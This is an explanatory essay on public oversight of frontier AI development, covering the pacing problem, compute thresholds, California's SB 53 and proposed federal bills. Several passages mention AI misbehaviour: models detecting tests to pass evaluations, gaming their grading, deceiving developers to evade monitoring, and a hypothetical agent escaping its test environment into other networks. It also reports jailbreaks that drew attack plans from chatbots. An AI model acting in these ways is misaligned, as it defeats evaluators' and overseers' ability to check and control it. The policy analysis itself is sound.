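# Public oversight of advanced AI development, and whether governance is keeping pace

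## What public oversight of AI development means and where it can act

Public oversight of AI development means that legislatures, regulators, courts, outside auditors and sometimes voters check and correct the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

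Few developers build frontier models because doing so is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It traces nearly two-thirds of the notable models of 2024 to the United States and about a quarter to China. These models affect people everywhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers, acknowledges that much of the world's population has no part in the conversation, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI. Someone in Nairobi whose hospital uses an American model cannot vote for the legislators who regulate it.

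People disagree about the remedy. Some want binding controls now. Others would start with disclosure and verification, so that later rules rest on evidence. Others think the urgency is overstated or that rules would be premature, and still others want citizens to have a direct say.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking oversight to do two different things. One is to oversee developers, by checking what they do and correcting them when they go wrong. The other is to shape AI development, by deciding what gets built and for whom. The definition in *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, includes both, since it covers the norms, laws and institutions that affect AI research and use as well as helping the world choose what part advanced AI will play. In practice, the second task tends to be neglected. Genus and Stirling warn in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that efforts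 at "responsible innovation" can end up managing a path that powerful interests have already picked, with little attention to whether it was the right one. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its own safety plan, but has no standing to say whether the product should exist. That question can go to a citizens' assembly (a group of people chosen by lot to study a question, deliberate and make recommendations), though an assembly would be ill-suited to inspecting a training run.

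### The life of a frontier model

Public oversight can act first on chips and data centres. They are the easiest part of AI development to see, because a building that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide. However, a general restriction on chips would also affect many users besides the leading developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably hold under half of the world's AI computing power. It adds that their share may grow much larger within a few years.

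Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the developer trains a model on a very large body of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, it refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, alternating this with tests until the model meets its specification. Outsiders see very little of either stage. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies usually limit what they reveal about training data, partly to protect trade secrets and security, though this can also hide the use of unlicensed copyrighted work. Independent laboratories also cannot afford to repeat the training themselves.

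The developer can then use the model internally before releasing it to customers. Outsiders get their first real chance to test the model at release, but their tests can mislead. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model tested could complete it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A tester with a smaller token budget would have wrongly concluded that the models could not do it. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes even tests with large token budgets less reliable.

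Finally, the model operates as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own using software tools such as a browser or a code editor. Harm becomes visible at this stage, and courts can act on it, but the cause may lie with the model's developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it, or the person who gave the instruction.

The table shows who could intervene at each stage. In it, a third-party audit means that a body the developer does not control examines the developer's models or practices. A disclosure law makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but does not require them to get permission before releasing a model. Under pre-release approval, a developer cannot release a model until an authority or an approved tester accepts the evidence of its safety.

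| Stage | What outsiders can see | Who could intervene, and how | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Buildings, power demand, estimates of chip stocks | Legislatures and agencies, through export licences and building or power permits; voters, through local elections and ballots | Licences and permits do. A vote does only where the law gives it that force |
| Training | Rough estimates of computing power; little about data or methods | Legislatures, through duties on large training runs; citizens' panels, through advice on what to build | Statutory duties do. A panel's advice does not, unless a legislature or the company adopts it |
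| Use inside the company | What the company publishes, and what auditors or whistleblowers report | Auditors, through access to systems and records; legislatures, through reporting duties | A voluntary audit does not, beyond its contract. A reporting duty compels a report, not a halt |
| Release | The product, the developer's safety documents, outside test results | Agencies, through testing or pre-release approval; legislatures, through disclosure laws | Voluntary testing does not. Approval can stop a release; a disclosure law compels publication only |
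| Operation as an agent | Incidents, complaints, court filings | Courts, through damages and injunctions; agencies, through orders to correct a fault | Yes, though usually after the harm |

Older powers, such as building permits and lawsuits, apply at the beginning and end of a model's life. In between, when a developer decides what the model will be able to do, oversight is binding only under statutes that just a few jurisdictions have begun to write.

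### Use before release

A rule that takes effect when a model is released doesn't cover what the model does before then. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public, and that outsiders know especially little about them. An agent running on a developer's own network may have the same tools as one a customer runs, so its mistakes could have effects outside the company.

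Its successes also have effects, because much of the work is building the next model. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an investor's newsletter, relays figures from an Anthropic essay: Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. On one task, making low-level chip code run faster, Claude's speedup rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, and the speedup was measured on only one task. An outsider can't tell from these figures how much slower the research would go without the model.

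If that trend continues far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that this must not happen without human oversight, given how uncertain researchers still are about alignment, or making models behave as their makers intend. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for an earlier step, when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected of future models. Zinner also reports that in a safety document dated one day earlier, the company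 judged that its newest model had not reached the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but both are the company's own judgments, and the public had no independent way to check either.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These voluntary steps would give outsiders a meaningfully better view of AI development at the company.

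### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Two older ideas about technology and law run through the whole debate, and writers often merge them.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, summarized the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He had argued more fully in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technologies were accelerating while legal mechanisms were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, obsolete rules govern some problems and no rules govern others.

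The full chapter, in a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), finds two faults in the law. Legislators write statutes as if circumstances will not change, and the institutions that could revise those statutes are getting slower. Legislatures rarely act on a subject, often do so after a disaster, and may then leave it alone for decades. Agencies must complete ever more analysis before issuing a rule. Courts follow precedent by design, and a case can take years. In the Microsoft antitrust case, a federal appeals court complained that it was judging conduct six years old, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". A 1958 American law, the Delaney Clause, banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found evidence that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, yet Congress did not update the clause until 1996.

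Marchant calls this evidence anecdotal, and his cases show different kinds of mismatch. In the Delaney case, advances in toxicology made a rule outdated. In another, Congress tied penalties for smog to an ozone standard that the government's environmental agency later changed, so one part of the law made another outdated. Only the Microsoft case involves products changing faster than a court could act. The difference in speed is clearer for AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

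Marchant saw two solutions, slowing the technology or speeding up the law, and thought history made the first very unlikely. The idea of slowing down has since resurfaced within the industry. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

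David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing that they exist or will come and being able to change the technology. Early on, people lack the knowledge, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, stresses the politics of that late stage, when constituencies that have grown up around the technology and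 have an interest in its survival resist control.

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are different problems, although Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the second as a restatement of the first. The pacing problem concerns speed, so faster procedures or rules that expire on a set date can ease it. Greater speed doesn't supply the knowledge and power that the Collingridge dilemma concerns. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would still not have known what to write about cars in 1908, and half a century later it would still have faced motorists, oil companies and suburbs that nobody could reach on foot.

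Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy reasonably objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and by Collingridge's own account, nobody can predict enough in the early days to say how much to spend. Croy's answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but far more predictable than the car of 1908.

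The historical record is also evidence against the absolute form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to civil aviation and nuclear power, where the danger was rare, complicated failures that were hard to analyse in advance. It argues that control worked anyway, largely because a modest number of technically competent organisations ran the systems and could build in layers of protection. It finds risks much harder to manage when they come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". Frontier AI's capabilities are about as diffuse as capabilities get, but a handful of companies still do the development, which is a fair argument for overseeing development as well as use. That concentration may not last, since Bengio and colleagues note that cheaper training methods already let smaller groups copy some of the leaders' abilities.

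AI also differs from Collingridge's picture in who lacks the knowledge. Nobody had it in 1908, whereas today's AI developers have some of it, including what went into a model and which safety problems came up during development. Disclosure can give the public that knowledge, but it cannot supply what the developers do not know themselves.

### Acting on thin evidence

For policymakers, these difficulties amount to what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Acting early risks entrenching ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm.

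Governments can act early by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, because developers can estimate that amount before a model exists. The threshold is 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's disclosure law, SB 53. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that this approach was reasonable when legislators drafted the European act, because pre-training then took 90% to 99% of all training computation and more of it reliably produced a more capable model. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, such as training a model on a stronger model's outputs or letting it reason for longer when it answers. A count of training operations captures these methods poorly or not at all.

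A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover too many models while also missing capable ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, many of them presumably well behind the frontier by then. Meanwhile, a capable model that gets much of its capability from the newer methods may stay below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues warn that extra computation at the time of use could weaken thresholds in this way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues for such thresholds, recommends that regulators update them and combine them with other measures. Combining them with other measures matters more, because a higher threshold would cover fewer models but miss more of the efficient ones.

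## The case for binding controls now

People who want binding controls now agree that the evidence about frontier AI is thin. They take that as a reason to act early, because the missing evidence could arrive in the form of a disaster. A binding control is a duty that a government sets and can enforce, for instance with fines or an order to stop. The argument has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards that should contain them.
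2. Some of the possible harms are irreversible.
3. Companies that are racing each other will not reliably stop when they should.
4. Conclusive evidence of danger may come too late to act on.

Supporters conclude that governments should impose binding controls before the evidence is conclusive.

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), makes most of this argument in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). To show that safeguards lag, she cites the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress. Its investigators posed as attackers and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, so this is direct evidence of weak safeguards. It is weaker evidence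 about harm, because carrying out an attack takes much more than a plan and attackers have other sources of advice.

The clearest irreversible harm would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot win back. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback and sits on OpenAI's board, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Kornbluh quotes a more urgent warning from him, of "a meaningful risk" in the next six to 12 months. Christiano does not endorse a particular law in either remark. Both are one expert's judgment, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.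 Supporters of early controls see this as the central difficulty, because only a takeover would settle the question.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice suggests he doubts that careful employees can restrain these companies from inside. The evidence dilemma described in his report supports the fourth premise, though the report does not recommend a law.

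Anthropic's chief executive partly accepts this point about companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or required to withhold it when they see signs of trouble. Kornbluh is more critical of Anthropic, quoting a warning in its stock-market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list a wide range of possible risks in such filings, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic plans to do so. But the company is telling investors that it might deploy a model even if it fails to verify the model's behaviour.

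Many organisations have reached the same conclusion without sharing Christiano's timetable. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter to Senate leaders. The signatories asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar argument in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026).

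### One model under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act answers this argument more fully than any other bill. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on November 19, 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A notice carried by Targeted News Service on December 2 announced a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they formally introduce a bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes that draft in more detail.

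Suppose that an imaginary company, Northgate, is training a model called Heron.

Northgate has to write a safety framework that states which dangers it will look for in Heron and what it will do if it finds them. Leading companies already publish such frameworks, but they choose the standards themselves. Under the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the government would set the standards Heron has to meet. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast Heron's capabilities grow or what goes into its development.

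**Outside testing.** Northgate's engineers want Heron to write code for its successor before any customer sees it. According to Kornbluh, government-assigned testers would check a model before release or broad internal use, so Northgate would have to wait. Hashim and colleagues describe these testers as government evaluators working inside the company. Either way, Northgate doesn't choose its own testers, and they check the model early enough to cover internal use.

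**Release.** The evaluators find that Heron gives workable instructions for disabling a substation. Northgate retrains it, and a second round of tests finds no problems. Northgate can then sell Heron unless the Commerce Secretary considers it unacceptably dangerous and blocks the release.

Four months later, a Heron agent at a shipping firm breaks out of its test environment and enters a supplier's computers. Northgate must report the incident and faces civil penalties if it breaks the rules. It may also have to compensate the supplier. Hashim and colleagues describe liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties, whereas Kornbluh describes liability for reasonably foreseeable injuries. A court could treat the two standards differently, because an action can be both unintended and hard to foresee.

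Now Heron agents start doing the same thing to hospitals, and the government orders Northgate to halt the model. Jacobs describes this as a targeted power for a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, which appeared before the draft text, objects that this phrase relies on judgment and gives nothing to measure. Whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure, with whatever evidence they had.

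The bill's timetable is a serious weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the power to issue emergency halt orders would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on New Year's Day 2027, most of Heron's story could not happen before July 2028. Northgate could train, release and replace the model before then. If Christiano's shorter estimate is right, the most dangerous months would fall within those 18 months, when the Commerce Secretary could halt models but would not yet have the embedded evaluators who could best explain when to do so.

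### The other proposals and their legal status

California's recommendations come from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the main recommendations are that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and that independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. This goes further than a single test before release. Kornbluh adds that state-licensed auditors would do the checking at the largest developers.

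An older federal bill, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, contains the plainest form of pre-release approval. It would keep an advanced system out of interstate or foreign commerce until the system met safety criteria in tests run by the Energy Department, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) gives the penalty as at least $1 million a day.

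| Proposal | Main powers | Legal status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government standards and evaluators, power to block a release, emergency orders, limits on capability growth | Discussion draft; not law |
| California's recommendations | State standards, continuous outside oversight, emergency shutdown, power to cap recursive self-improvement | Recommendations; the governor-elect says he will work with the legislature on them from January |
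| House "kill switch" bill | Government power to shut down or restrict risky models | Sponsors unveiled it in July 2026; not law |
| Sanders-Casar proposal | Ban on recursive self-improvement | Proposal by members of Congress; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before release, with independent bodies doing the checks | New Senate bill; not law |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent checks and power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill; not law |
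| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No sale until a system meets federal criteria | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025; not law |

These proposals also differ over state law. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws (preemption). By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills all left stronger state laws in place. That is a large concession to states such as California, and it means a developer could face two regulators with different tests.

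#### Shutdown powers

"Kill switch" can mean either a government power to shut down AI models or a shutdown mechanism that companies must maintain. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, describes a government power to shut models down or restrict them. According to Kornbluh, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would instead require the biggest companies to maintain a working off switch for their strongest models. Both measures are needed, because a shutdown order is useless if the company cannot carry it out, and the public has little protection if only the company decides when to use the switch. Under California's recommendations, which sensibly combine the two, companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, and the state could order their use.

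Even a working shutdown switch has limits. Bureau of AI calls a shutdown order "a paper control" if nobody can execute it, or if nobody has mapped its effects on the systems that depend on the model. A hospital that uses Heron to schedule operations needs to know what will happen if Heron suddenly becomes unavailable. A switch on Northgate's servers also wouldn't stop copies running elsewhere if Northgate had published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run the model) or someone had stolen them.

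#### Limits on recursive self-improvement

The proposals range from a ban, put forward by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, to an adjustable limit. A California proposal would give the state authority to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The SAFE draft would let CAISI require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as enough to forbid fully automated AI research.

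All of the proposed controls need to distinguish a useful tool from a model that designs its own successor. The Governor of California defines recursive self-improvement as design "without human input". Read literally, that would exempt a company where one engineer approves whatever the model proposes. The SAFE draft avoids this loophole with the word "meaningful", but someone then has to decide what counts as meaningful oversight when Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and hours, but like compute thresholds, they would miss better methods. A limit on capability growth would target the right thing, but it would require a measure that developers could not easily game.

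### Whether a regulator could tell a dangerous model from a safe one

If all four premises are true, waiting looks dangerous. But they do not establish that pre-release approval would help, because that also requires a regulator who can tell dangerous models from safe ones well enough to justify the delay.

Some supporters of oversight acknowledge that AI systems cannot yet be reliably tested for safety. In the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private testers because "the tests don't exist yet". Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, whose evaluations of severe risk and third-party audits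 depend on methods that nobody has yet developed.

An imperfect test could still reduce the share of dangerous models released. In a hypothetical case, 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, and approve 860, of which 5 are dangerous. The share of dangerous models among those released would fall from 5% to about 0.6%, with about two safe models held up for each dangerous one blocked. People are more likely to accept those delays if they think a single dangerous model could do irreversible harm.

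So an approval system can be worthwhile even with a fairly poor test. It works badly if the most dangerous models are also the best at passing, which is possible now that models more often detect that they are being tested. If half of the 50 dangerous models behaved well enough to pass every time, the regulator would approve those 25 and two or three of the other 25, and about 3% of the approved models would be dangerous. Those dangerous models would also have an official certificate, which might lead customers to drop their own precautions.

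Kornbluh answers by putting the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does. If Northgate can't show that Heron meets the standard, even because the tests are too weak, it doesn't release Heron. By contrast, under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

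While the tests remain poor, the outcome of an approval process may depend almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Requiring companies to prove safety amounts to a moratorium if no test can prove it. If the government must instead prove danger, and no test can do that either, it will seldom be able to use its power to block. Supporters of approval could clarify their position by stating how much evidence would be enough to grant it.

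A second reply is that governments can have the tests built, and that a law would speed this up. Senator Mark Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) concedes that there is no common way to identify when an AI model becomes dangerous. It would have the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree within six months on hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own safeguards. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also has a learning stage. The Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable reading by a research institute that worries about superintelligence.

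An agency facing a deadline might have to publish a standard before scientists have found a valid one. More money would help them find it. Kornbluh puts the testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends overseeing drugs. She would also write default rules into the statute, to take effect if an agency missed its deadline. Those rules would have to be good, since a slow agency could leave them in place for years.

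Even a regulator that can recognise danger may choose not to act. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, and the SAFE draft gives the power to block to the Commerce Secretary, who already answers to the president. She would therefore let citizens sue to enforce the rules and let state attorneys general enforce federal requirements. That would make enforcement less dependent on one official, though lawsuits are poorly suited to stopping a release that is only days away.

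### Drugs, aircraft and pathogens

The comparison with drugs is strongest on who should have to produce evidence when a product's effects are uncertain. A drug company profits from its product and knows it best, so the law makes the company gather the evidence before selling it. The same reasoning applies fairly well to a frontier developer.

The comparison with drug approval fits less well on what counts as evidence. A drug is a fixed substance that a company proposes for a stated use. Researchers give it to some patients and not to others, then compare the outcomes. Heron has no single stated use. People will ask it about tax returns and enzymes, and its abilities will change when someone gives it new tools or a larger token budget. Unlike a drug, it may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

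Aircraft are a closer match in one respect, since regulators check a complicated design against many possible failures. They can do this because engineers understand flight and can draw on decades of accident investigations. Earlier work on technological risk credited aviation's success to competent organisations with layers of protection. Nobody yet knows which layers would work for a general-purpose model.

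A regulator can stop most further harm from an aircraft or a medicine by grounding the fleet or withdrawing the drug, but nobody can recall an AI model whose weights are on thousands of private computers. This makes a check before release more valuable for AI than for aircraft, even though the check is less reliable.

Kelly's framework makes better use of history because it draws on controls for pathogens, weapons and nuclear sites. Biosafety levels govern how a laboratory handles a dangerous organism long before there is a product to sell, so they suit a model that its developer is already using internally. The Pentagon likewise stations staff in contractors' factories while work is under way. But assigning a biosafety level requires knowing roughly what the organism does, and much of the work with a new frontier model is finding out what it does.

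### Rivals outside the law's reach

Binding controls must also cover enough of the companies competing to develop advanced AI. A developer that voluntarily waits for a test can fall behind rivals that don't, but under a common rule it loses no ground to rivals the rule covers, because they must wait too. This is the best answer to the complaint that regulation punishes careful developers.

Binding controls handicap the developers they cover against competitors beyond the law's reach. An American law could bind American developers and keep unapproved foreign products off the American market, but a Chinese developer could go on training and selling elsewhere. Kornbluh reports that Chinese laboratories have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. This partly supports the case for controls, because slowing the leaders also slows followers who rely on copying, though it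 would not slow a rival that can do the research itself.

Binding controls differ in how much they would reduce a lead over rivals they don't cover. If the nearest such rival is several months behind, a few weeks of testing before each release gives up little of that lead. A lasting cap on recursive self-improvement could let a rival without one catch up and then pull ahead, so the case for a cap depends far more on an international agreement. Kornbluh quotes President Trump as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

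## The case for disclosure and verification first

A regulator that cannot yet tell a dangerous model from a safe one can make developers disclose what they know, let outsiders check it, and write stricter rules once there is evidence to base them on. This gives it an option between blocking releases on the basis of weak tests and doing nothing. Many people who favour this approach accept that stricter rules may turn out to be necessary, but think a legislature that wrote them today would be guessing.

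Supporters of this approach take their slogan, "trust but verify", from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, restates the argument a year after California turned it into law. It starts from the evidence dilemma and argues that a disclosure law reduces it by producing some of the missing evidence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices, provided they disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. According to the report, this "combines flexibility with independent accountability".

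Companies plainly know things the public doesn't, but the argument also depends on someone being able to check what they disclose and on a legislature acting on the results. An advocate at Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wrote in the Washington Examiner that "we are flying blind", because almost everything known about the pace of AI comes from developers with billions in investment to justify. If so, a law that only collected more statements from those developers would not help much.

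Ziosi and colleagues do not claim that disclosure is enough. They write that California's law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that the state still has to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. So they disagree with supporters of binding controls mostly about whether disclosure should come first and how long the learning stage can safely last.

### California's SB 53, duty by duty

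California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose Northgate, the imaginary company that trained Heron, earns $2 billion a year.

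Most of Northgate's duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve either expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm.

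Northgate must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover but lets Northgate decide what to say about each. The topics include how the company determines that a model has a dangerous capability, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risk that Heron gets around oversight while in use inside the company. Northgate must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

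Northgate must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases Heron. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Northgate may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

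Before Heron's release, when outsiders see least, Northgate's main duty is to report confidentially to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of Heron. These summaries, like incident reports, are exempt from the state's public records law.

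Northgate must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Northgate has to report the theft of Heron's weights, or a loss of control, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The Heron agent's break-in to a supplier's computers would probably never appear in a report unless the agent had also deceived Northgate.

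SB 53's whistleblower protections partly make up for this. Northgate may not silence or punish employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, Northgate must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who finds the same problem has to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

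Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it. But the law also makes it a violation for a company not to follow its own framework, which is probably the law's most important change. Leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but they could ignore them without legal consequence.

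SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It gives the state documents, tips from employees, and the right to sue over false statements. It doesn't give any agency the power to test Heron or inspect Northgate's records, and it doesn't require Northgate to hire an auditor. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to build its capacity for evaluation, and that the government must receive enough information about serious incidents.

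### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model as California's SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The governor's amendments brought New York's bill closer to California's, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two statutes now have "largely identical scope". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" and consider the convergence more important.

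Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A company that complies with California's law has presumably done most of the work needed to comply in the other states. The consensus is weaker evidence that California's approach works, because New York settled on it within months of SB 53's passage, before anyone could have learned much from the law.

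### The federal version

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that Congress build on the state laws through "reverse federalism," in which states work out a common set of rules and Congress then adopts them nationally, overriding the state versions. OpenAI's proposed minimum requirements go beyond SB 53 by including yearly independent audits.

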